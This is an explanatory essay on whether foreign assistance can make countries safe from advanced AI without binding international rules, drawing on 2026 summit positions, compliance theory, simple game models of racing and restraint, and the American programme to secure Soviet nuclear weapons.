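# Whether international assistance can secure national AI safety without binding international rules

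## What assistance, binding rules and sovereignty mean in this question

Governments disagree about how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe when its effects cross borders. One view is that each country should run its own AI safety programme, and that countries with more expertise should help others build theirs. Such a programme consists of the laws, testing bodies, specialist staff and emergency teams that a state uses to try to prevent serious harm from AI. The other view is that national programmes leave gaps that only common rules, binding on every state, can close. Few people on either side object to countries helping each other, but the two sides disagree about whether that help is enough without binding rules.

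The United States has argued most bluntly against common rules. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that AI governance must be local and that Washington totally rejects global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In the same speech, he offered partner countries finance and technical help. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (*US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

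The leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal in September 2026, published in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, meaning outside checks that a state or company has kept its promises. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) likewise called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

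The United Nations secretariat's proposal falls between assistance and binding rules. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. These elements resemble rules, but his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty" and not regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own national safety infrastructure, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

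### What counts as assistance

Assistance is money, equipment, training, advice, testing or access to technology that a state receives to run its own safety programme. Many states need this help. Gill, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and similar emergencies, while low-income countries have six. Many governments also cannot test a foreign company's model, even when their own hospitals or banks depend on it.

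Much of what governments offer as AI cooperation is help with adoption rather than safety. Kratsios announced that several American finance agencies had started programmes to help developing countries import American AI, and that a new Tech Prosperity Corps would place volunteers with partner governments to help them use AI applications in public services. Such help becomes safety assistance when it also makes the recipient government better able to test, supervise or secure the systems it buys, but a donor could spend a great deal on adoption without doing any of that.

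The assistance-only model is international cooperation that offers help but places no binding international safety duty on anyone, including the country giving the help. A country that is home to a leading AI company could train regulators all over the world and still have no binding duty to other states over how that company behaves.

### A scale from help to verified duties

A binding international rule is a duty that a state owes other states under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A non-binding standard, such as a code, recommendation or declaration, is an agreed norm that creates no legal duty. The options form a rough scale from assistance to inspection.

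| Form of cooperation | What the state owes other states | How others learn that it has fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional help | Nothing | The state tells them, or harm occurs |
| Conditional help | No legal duty, but it loses the benefit if it does not meet the conditions | The giver checks before paying or admitting |
| Non-binding standard with peer review | No legal duty, though other states expect it to take part | Experts from other states examine its record and report |
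| Binding duty without verification | A legal duty | Its own reports, leaks, or harm |
| Binding duty with verification | A legal duty, and a duty to admit checks | Outside inspectors or evaluators |

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which belongs in the top row unless donors attach safety terms. It aims to raise about three billion dollars in initial pledges, and the summit declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Participants in Bridgetown also suggested that countries in a region could share a pool of the specialised chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

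Conditional assistance is help, market access or membership that a state receives only if it meets stated safety conditions. President Macron of France came close to proposing it when he told the summit that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the text. Conditional assistance is hard to classify as either voluntary or binding. A state is legally free to refuse the condition, but one that cannot do without the market may find it harder to ignore than a treaty.

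Most AI diplomacy has produced non-binding standards. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which listed voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitment to regulate, as The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reported. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a briefing from a British development research programme, explains the preference for such texts: states can adopt them faster and adapt them more easily, and more states join because non-compliance carries no built-in penalty. For that same reason, a long list of signatories is poor evidence that any of them has changed its policies.

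In a peer review, experts from other states would examine a state's safety record. They could not compel changes, but the review would add some pressure. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, already assesses how ready countries are for AI, but it produces each report together with bodies of the country concerned, so the process is closer to advice than to scrutiny.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, including to countries outside Europe. The treaty legally binds the states that ratify it, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those states report to one another on what they have done, and no outside inspectors check the companies that build AI, so the convention belongs in the fourth row.

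A worldwide duty aimed at the most dangerous models exists only in proposals. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), by Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes binding states on only two dangers: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The duties would cover models that took more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and that also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵, so Stauffacher's rule would cover far fewer models. Below his threshold, cooperation would be voluntary and most policy would stay national. He bases the proposal on bank regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system but kept the rest of bank supervision national.

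Such a duty could come with or without verification. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and his Finnish colleagues want an institution that Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The appeal itself is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency or mandatory testing regime, and governments would still have to negotiate both.

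The scale ranks options by how much a state owes, not by how well they work. A vague treaty may change less than a strict loan condition. A state can also receive help and accept duties together. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher thinks poorer countries will accept binding AI rules only as part of a similar bargain, and warns that much of the Global South believes the nuclear promise has not been fully kept. Evidence that help is useful therefore does not show that help alone is enough.

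### Binding at home without being bound abroad

A state with no international obligations on AI can still have strict, enforceable AI laws. Much of the argument about "binding rules" goes wrong because people confuse international obligations with domestic law. American companies can be bound by national rules even if American officials reject global governance, and Kratsios himself spoke in favour of a national policy framework.

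In practice, binding rules on AI came first from domestic law. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described binding rules with fines in the European Union and strict binding rules for companies in China, while the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments. According to the paper, the main purpose of the Chinese rules was to control information rather than to make AI safe. The European law is partly domestic and partly international, because it applies inside each member state much as national law does but comes from institutions that those states created by treaty.

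Some critics of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal would rely more on domestic law. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and that the European Union and the United States could hold the leading companies to account now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer intrusion (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

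Outside experts can help a ministry draft a law, train the people who will apply it, and lend it a laboratory until it has its own. Stauffacher observes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and that many lack even basic data protection law. He wants model evaluation, incident response and regulatory design to become a standing part of development cooperation. In the strongest version of the assistance-only model, countries would therefore have binding national laws, many of them written with foreign help.

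National law still has two weaknesses in that world. A government can repeal its own law without breaking a promise to anyone. A later American administration, for example, rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI safety. National law also has limited reach. Barbados can regulate what a company sells in Barbados, but it has little practical control over how that company trains and tests a model in California, so the country most exposed to a danger may not be the one whose law needs to change. Assistance is a much more direct remedy for a state that lacks the means to act safely than for one that has the means but gains by not using them.

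### Two meanings of sovereignty, and a third use of the word

A sovereignty objection is the claim that each state is entitled to decide a matter for itself, so outside rules, inspection or direction are illegitimate or unacceptable. It draws on two ideas in international law.

Sovereignty involves two principles that matter here, consent and non-intervention. Consent means that, with few exceptions, a state owes other states only the duties it has accepted. On non-intervention, Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter provides that nothing in the Charter authorises the UN to intervene in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", or requires members to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. The exception is enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which allows the Security Council to act against threats to peace. The article restrains the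 UN as an organisation. It doesn't list which matters are domestic, and it doesn't stop states from negotiating a treaty on AI.

Sovereignty includes the right to make treaties. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the present court in The Hague, ruled against Germany for refusing to let the *Wimbledon*, a ship carrying munitions, through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to keep the canal open. The court held that the right to enter into international engagements is an attribute of sovereignty, and that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by exercising that right. Because a government is free to refuse a proposed AI treaty, "this would violate our sovereignty" is a weak objection to it, and a government that raises this objection often just considers the treaty a bad bargain.

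The sovereignty objection is stronger when countries have little real say in the rules. According to the UN advisory body that Stauffacher cites, 118 countries are party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. If a few governments write the rules and then make trade depend on them, the other countries' agreement will be only formal. Inspection raises a further difficulty, because a government may accept a rule but not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

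Governments can also appeal to sovereignty to demand more control over AI companies. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked in Bridgetown whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents, software that carries out tasks online with little supervision, hacked a bank in her country, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Here the buyer sets the terms, unlike in conditional assistance, and a small state is trying to govern what happens on its own territory in response to a danger from outside.

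"Sovereign AI" usually means something different from regulatory sovereignty. Stauffacher separates three claims that the phrase combines: control over data centres and cloud services, the ambition to train leading models at home, and the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content. Only the last is regulatory sovereignty. Kratsios included all three when he defined real AI sovereignty as "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models, and sovereign policies". But a country can own a data centre full of American chips without having any AI safety law, or regulate strictly without owning a data centre.

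Countries have reasons to want their own infrastructure. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. But a country that builds its infrastructure with imported technology may replace one dependence with another. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, wrote that the United States was offering partners AI sovereignty on its own terms while many of them were trying to depend on it less. Of the three, the ambition to train leading models matters most for safety. Stauffacher expects it to set off competition that makes a country less willing to accept outside limits, whereas national control of data centres is largely compatible with cooperation.

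### Who builds the models and who tests them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Training means running huge amounts of data through specialised chips until the model can write, program, plan and use other software. The company decides how large the model will be, which tests it must pass, who may use it and when. It makes several of these decisions before anyone outside the company has seen the model, which can already do damage while the company is testing it.

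An AI safety institute (Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute) is a public body that tests advanced models and advises its government on their risks. An institute's staff might try to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or check whether it stays within the limits it was given. They need access to models to do this, which is why the Norwegian-Finnish appeal calls for qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess risks. An institute can stop a release only if domestic law gives it that power.

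Foreign help can increase the number of safety institutes, but few states host frontier developers. Stauffacher finds the full combination of energy, computing power, data, talent and capital only among a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe. An international duty on the training of frontier models would therefore apply to very few governments at first, and these governments are the most likely to give assistance and the least likely to need it. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal.

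### Three tests

Any assistance programme, for AI or an older field, can pass one test and fail another, so it helps to keep three questions separate.

The usual evidence that a recipient's capacity has risen is new laws, trained staff, working laboratories and response teams. These are the easiest results for donors to count, but a formally established team may never have handled an incident.

Whether the danger fell is harder to show, because the harm may be rare and other things change at the same time. The danger may also come from a country that received no help.

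**Did the result last after the help or goodwill ended?** A programme can work for years while a donor pays the salaries and the two governments are on good terms. How much of it remains afterwards depends on whether the recipient has its own money, laws and reasons to continue it.

Assistance with language testing can increase a country's capacity without making it safer. The UN's scientific panel on AI has urged countries to test models in their own languages, since models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Suppose a donor pays for a Caribbean testing centre, and the centre finds that a model's safeguards fail in a local creole. The country can now detect the failure, but the danger falls only if the developer repairs the model or the government keeps it out of use. Someone must also test new models after the grant runs out.

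## When assistance should work in theory

Whether foreign help makes a country safer depends first on why the country was unsafe. A state with a capacity problem wants to act safely but lacks the money, skills or institutions. A state with an incentive problem could act safely but gains by not doing so, often because others bear the harm. The two can look alike from outside, and scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which better explains why states fall short of their treaty obligations.

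### Two explanations of broken promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. A state need not join a treaty that does not suit it. Negotiations often take years, during which officials may change their minds about what their country wants. Once the treaty is in force, civil servants tend to follow it routinely, because weighing the pros and cons afresh each time would take considerable resources. Chayes and Chayes called the view that states usually comply an assumption, no more open to proof than the opposite view that states keep promises only when it is in their interest. They preferred it because it draws attention to practical ways of improving compliance.

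They gave three main reasons why states fall short. Treaty language is often ambiguous, large social and economic changes take time, and many governments lack the capacity to do what they promised. A treaty may oblige governments to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, for example, but power stations and vehicles produce most of the gas, so the government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, find scientists and inspectors, and then enforce the result. Rich countries struggle with this too. UN inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had both the will and the means to control such exports.

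This view became known as the managerial school. Its remedies are better ways of settling disputes, more openness, and technical and financial help. But Chayes and Chayes also described how lack of capacity is no excuse for violating the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Only states carry out such tests, and any state, however poor, can refrain from them.

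Restraint in AI depends only partly on a government's capacity. A government can stop a dangerous project it runs itself, but to restrain private companies it needs legal powers and staff who understand what the companies are doing, so even a rich country can lack the capacity to do it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but disputed what it proved. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect members to break. A good compliance record may therefore mean only that the treaties require little of their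 members.

They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, roughly what both sides had planned. Chayes and Chayes themselves mentioned a similar problem with the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

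Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. They modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Even threatening to suspend it permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The pattern matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the values chosen for the model.

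Downs and colleagues' clearest case of deliberate violation involves the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s. The treaty allowed the conversion of battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Both navies knew how to build smaller ships, and Downs and colleagues concluded that technical and financial assistance was irrelevant.

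The rules on oil pollution by tankers give both schools some support. For more than two decades governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. From 1978 they required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the oil and are visible to inspectors in port. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits the change to greater transparency, but port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about 20,000 dollars a day.

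The critics are right that a high rate of compliance cannot show that assistance is enough for states to meet demanding duties, but their own evidence has gaps. Several arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions, and Downs and colleagues could not say whether these were real exceptions or a by-product of the Soviet collapse. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

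### Hard and soft law

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats legal strength as a matter of degree. The hardest agreements are binding and precise, and give a court or another third party authority to interpret and apply them. An agreement is softer if any of these elements is weak, so a binding treaty can still be soft, for instance when its wording is too vague for anyone to show a breach.

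Abbott and Snidal observed that most international law is soft and considered this a sensible choice in many cases. Softer agreements are easier to reach and adapt, and they intrude less on sovereignty. Hard law is more useful when a state has to rely on promises that others will later be tempted to break.

States that begin with soft commitments can adopt hard rules later. European and North American governments agreed in 1979 only to cooperate on air pollution that crosses borders. They added limits on sulphur emissions in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. Enforcement of world trade rules also grew stronger as cooperation deepened. Under the old system, either party to a dispute could block the ruling, whereas the World Trade Organization adopts rulings unless all members agree to reject them. Downs and colleagues saw this change as evidence that states accept stronger enforcement when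 they want deeper cooperation.

### Help for a state that lacks the means

In the simplest capacity problem, a state would gain more from a safety programme than the programme costs, but it cannot raise the money or find the engineers. A loan or a training course may be all it needs.

In many cases, a safety programme would cost a state more than the state itself would gain. Suppose a programme costs a state 10 and brings it benefits of 7, while other countries gain 20 because accidents there become less likely to spread. The state would lose 3 by acting alone, so it does nothing, even though the total benefits are 27. Aid of just over 3 would make the programme worthwhile for the state and still leave the other countries with a net gain of almost 17. The fund attached to the ozone treaty applies a similar principle by paying developing countries for the extra cost of complying.

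Strictly speaking, this state also has a small incentive problem, because even a rich country would decline a programme on those terms. A little aid is enough because the state gains nothing from the danger itself, so nobody has to persuade it to give up an advantage over a rival.

Three things can still go wrong. If the gain of 20 is spread evenly over ten countries, each gains only 2, so none will pay the 3 alone and the donors need an agreement among themselves. The recipient may exaggerate its costs, which it knows better than the donors do. And if the 10 is a yearly cost, the gap returns every year, so the state has a reason to stop when the grant ends. The programme is much more likely to last if the help brings the yearly cost below 7, for instance by training local staff to replace foreign consultants.

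### Paying a rival to hold back

The calculation changes when each state gains by moving ahead of the other. Suppose each of two countries can either race to build a more powerful AI system or wait until it can make the system safe. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to one country, and the figures are the same for the other.

| The state's choice | Its rival restrains | Its rival races |
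|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 8 | 1 |
| Race | 10 | 3 |

Each state would get 8 if both showed restraint, but only 3 if both raced. Whatever its rival does, however, a state gets 2 more by racing than by showing restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state lacks knowledge or equipment, so training its regulators would not change the payoffs.

If a third party pays each state more than 2 for restraint, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. The payment needed depends on the payoff from racing against a restrained rival. If that payoff is 60 instead of 10, the payment must exceed 52 for each state. Few donors could afford that if the prize were economic or military dominance, and the states in the race may be richer than any donor.

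The payment also fails if a state can take it and race in secret. A state that collects the payment *p* either way gets 10 + *p* from racing and 8 + *p* from restraint, so *p* doesn't affect its choice. The donor has to be able to withhold the money from a state that races. The payment must exceed 4 if the donor catches a secret racer half the time, and 20 if it catches one in ten.

A rule that fines a state more than 2 for racing would have the same effect as the payment and would need the same verification. Paying for restraint therefore does not avoid verification, which is the most intrusive part of a binding rule. A government that refuses inspectors on grounds of sovereignty would also have to refuse inspectors sent by whoever is paying it.

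The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on promises without checks. The treaty has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). If the treaty had rewarded compliance, the Soviet Union could have collected the reward while breaking the rules. Wasil and colleagues also noted that the chemical weapons agency, like the nuclear one, combines inspections with help for peaceful uses, so that assistance makes binding duties more attractive without replacing them.

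Rivals may also restrain each other without a donor or a court if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose each promises restraint but will race in every later round once the other cheats. With a prize of 10, a state that cheats gains an extra 2 now and loses 5 in every later round. Restraint is worthwhile if each state values the next round at least two-sevenths as much as the present one. With a prize of 60, each must value the next round at least about 91% as much. The threat also deters little if the winner expects a lead so large that its rival can never catch up.

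Even this kind of cooperation depends on finding out who has cheated. The political scientist Dai noted that theorists of repeated rivalry expect international institutions to supply this information, but that researchers had made little effort to specify how. The nuclear non-proliferation regime uses routine and special inspections, while most human rights bodies have much weaker means of checking compliance.

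### When information may be enough

The payoff from racing against a restrained rival might be 6, instead of the 10 in the table, if officials have learned that an unsafe system would damage their own country too. A state would then do better to show restraint when its rival does, because the payoff from restraint is 8. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of 3 instead of 1. This is an assurance game, in which each state is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

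With these figures, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Credible information can raise its confidence above that level without any payment or penalty. A non-binding standard may also be enough. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) argued that such standards can work in simple coordination problems, where states mainly need an obvious common course to follow.

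Declarations alone are weak evidence, though. Even a state that intends to race wants its rival to restrain, because it then gets 6 instead of 3, so it has good reason to sound peaceful. Test results that the other side can reproduce and visits to laboratories are more convincing. Assistance could help a great deal here, for instance by giving both sides the tools to check each other's claims. Joint research on the dangers might even turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by lowering the apparent value of winning. But governments cannot count on that result, and each may suspect that the other still values the prize at 10.

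Safety assistance between rivals can be hard to arrange and can even increase risk. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Such trust is likely to be scarce between rivals racing to develop AI. Hatz also described a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Assistance that makes a system safer may likewise encourage its owner to take more risks.

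### Weakest links and concentrated risks

Even when assistance works, its value depends on how one country's safety affects everyone else's. Economists usually measure a shared benefit by adding up each country's contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one country discovers a technique that all can use.

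Suppose three countries protect themselves against a contagious danger at levels of 9, 9 and 2. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection is 2. Raising a strong country from 9 to 10 adds nothing, but raising the weak one from 2 to 5 brings everyone to 5. Eradicating smallpox was similar, because the disease could return from any country where it still circulated. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) found milder versions of both rules in many cross-border problems, including building dykes and monitoring the atmosphere.

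Weakest-link problems also favour voluntary cooperation. A country that lets its own contribution fall reduces its own protection, so it has less to gain by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as the theory predicted, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. However, Barbieri and Malueg showed in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best outcome of voluntary contributions is inefficient when participants do not know one another's costs.

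The "weakest" state is the one where safety falls furthest short of the danger. It may be a rich country doing something very risky, although a donor can easily assume it is the poorest. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real AI risk. In the first case, 18 of 20 states each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and the other two each have a 5% chance. In the second, the 18 each have a 1% chance and the other two each have a 0.1% chance. The table shows the chance of at least one accident somewhere during the year.

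| Yearly risk in each state | Overall risk without aid | Overall risk after perfect aid to the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 states at 0.1%, two at 5% | 11.4% | 9.75% |
| 18 states at 1%, two at 0.1% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

The calculation multiplies together the states' chances of avoiding an accident and subtracts the result from one. In the first case this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁸ × 0.95², or 11.4%. Even "perfect aid", which removes all the risk in the 18 states and which no real programme could achieve, leaves most of the danger in place. Halving the risk in the other two states, with no aid to the 18, would reduce the total to about 6.6%. In the second case, perfect aid removes almost all the danger. Which case is closer to AI depends on where its risks arise, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about that.

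The figures assume that an accident in one state doesn't change the chance of one elsewhere. That may well not hold for AI, since many countries can depend on the same model and suffer from the same fault. If each country's own risk stays the same, shared causes generally make a year with at least one accident less likely but a year with several more likely. If, in the first case, the two riskier states always had their accidents together, and the 18 had accidents only at those times, the overall risk would be 5%. Perfect aid to the 18 would not lower it, although fewer countries would be hit.

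## American help to secure Soviet nuclear weapons and material

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons and an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons when it collapsed in 1991, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that later ran the American aid programme. Russia, the largest of the 15 successor states, could not afford to guard this arsenal properly or to destroy it, and American officials feared that unpaid guards and scientists would sell material or knowledge abroad.

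In December 1991, Congress passed an Act that let the Pentagon spend up to 400 million dollars helping the Soviet Union's successor states move, store and destroy weapons. The programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, is better known as Nunn-Lugar, after the Act's sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

Nunn-Lugar assistance was conditional from the start. Before a country could receive money, the American president had to certify that it was committed to spending its own resources on the work, letting the United States verify the destruction of weapons, and complying with arms control agreements, among other conditions. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify Russia because it doubted that Russia was being honest about chemical and biological weapons. New projects stopped until Congress allowed a waiver.

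### The terms of the help

The two governments set the legal terms in the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992; "SSD" stands for safe, secure dismantlement), usually called the umbrella agreement. Russia had to admit American officials and contractors, exempt their work from taxes and customs duties, and protect the equipment from seizure. If a contractor damaged Russian state property or injured Russian personnel, Russia could not sue, except over a contract. It also took responsibility for claims by third parties.

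American officials had the right to examine how Russia used the help, "if possible at sites of their location or use". They could also inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended. Russia could use the words "if possible" to keep the officials away from sensitive places.

The agreement was legally binding, but most of its duties protected American money and staff. It set no standard for how well Russia had to guard its weapons. The United States promised no fixed sum, since all the work depended on Congress providing the money. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

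Each government awarded contracts under its own laws, so the Pentagon could pay companies directly instead of giving cash to Russian ministries. Some of the money went to Russian firms. *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations*, an account by the former American official Koch, mentions the shipyards that the Pentagon paid to dismantle submarines. This work gave several Russian ministries a reason to defend the programme. Koch puts the programme's total funding at 852 million dollars for the fiscal years 1992 to 1994, about half of it for Russia, and at 1.185 billion for 1997 to 1999, nearly three-quarters of it for Russia.

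The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme to protect the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used to make weapons. It installed fences, cameras and radiation monitors, put seals on containers, and replaced paper records with databases that tracked how much material each building held. It spent more than a billion dollars over two decades, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

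Other rich countries joined the effort on a larger scale in 2002, when the G8, which then included Russia, launched the Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They pledged up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, at first mainly for projects in Russia. The other members suspended Russia from the G8 in 2014, but the partnership continued under the G7 and worked in other countries.

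### The official tally

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the totals from shortly before the umbrella agreement expired. The starting figures are for the former Soviet Union around 1994.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Destroyed or deactivated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
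| Silos for these missiles | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The programme also improved security at all 24 warhead storage sites on its list and paid for 616 train shipments of warheads to safer storage or destruction.

The missile and submarine figures are solid evidence of work done, but the warhead figure doesn't prove that anyone dismantled the warheads. The agency counts a warhead as deactivated when the programme has destroyed the missile that carried it. The tally also doesn't separate out the weapons Russia would have scrapped anyway because they were old or a treaty required it.

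Some of the money did not achieve its purpose. The Pentagon spent nearly 100 million dollars on a plant in Siberia to dispose of liquid rocket fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel for space launches. Afterwards it sought firmer written commitments before building anything.

### Project Sapphire

The programme's best-known success took place in Kazakhstan. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) traces it to the Ulba metal plant, which had made fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarine and still held almost 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20 bombs. The plant was nearly bankrupt, had not paid its staff for months, and had little protection for the uranium.

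Kazakhstan was then preparing to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require it to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. While preparing them for inspection, the government decided to offer the uranium to the United States. The plant's director approached an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in September 1993, and in December sent him a note giving the uranium's quantity and enrichment level, 90%. Washington took another month to respond.

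Some American officials wanted Russia to take the material back, but Russian leaders showed no interest. They may not have known what was there. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin 1995) reported that Russia's atomic energy ministry expected to find 27.5 kg of uranium-235 dioxide powder and some beryllium alloy, but the Americans took away 558 kg of uranium-235.

A team of 31 Americans arrived in October 1994 and worked 12 hours a day, six days a week. By 11 November they had packed the uranium into 448 containers, according to the National Security Archive (2014), which published the declassified records. Military aircraft then flew it to the United States, where the Energy Department diluted it for use in power stations. Kazakhstan received part of its payment as medical supplies, vehicles and computers. The price was secret, but Laumulin cited estimates of 15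 to 30 million dollars.

Kazakhstan's problem was almost entirely one of capacity. Its government had no use for the uranium and wanted to get rid of it, but had no safe way to move it. Once the uranium was gone, Kazakhstan no longer had to guard it, so the result lasted without further American money. Kassenova stresses the trust between the two governments, and after the operation Kazakh officials told the Americans about other dangers, including spent fuel that contained tons of plutonium.

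A binding treaty also contributed. The prospect of inspections under it had prompted Kazakhstan to check what it had, and Laumulin wrote that joining the treaty made it inappropriate to keep such material.

### Treaties alongside the money

Treaties played an even larger part in removing the nuclear weapons left in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine. START, signed in July 1991, had committed the Soviet Union to deep cuts in long-range weapons. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, the three countries and Russia took over that commitment, and the three also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Koch says all the warheads were back in Russia by the end of 1996.

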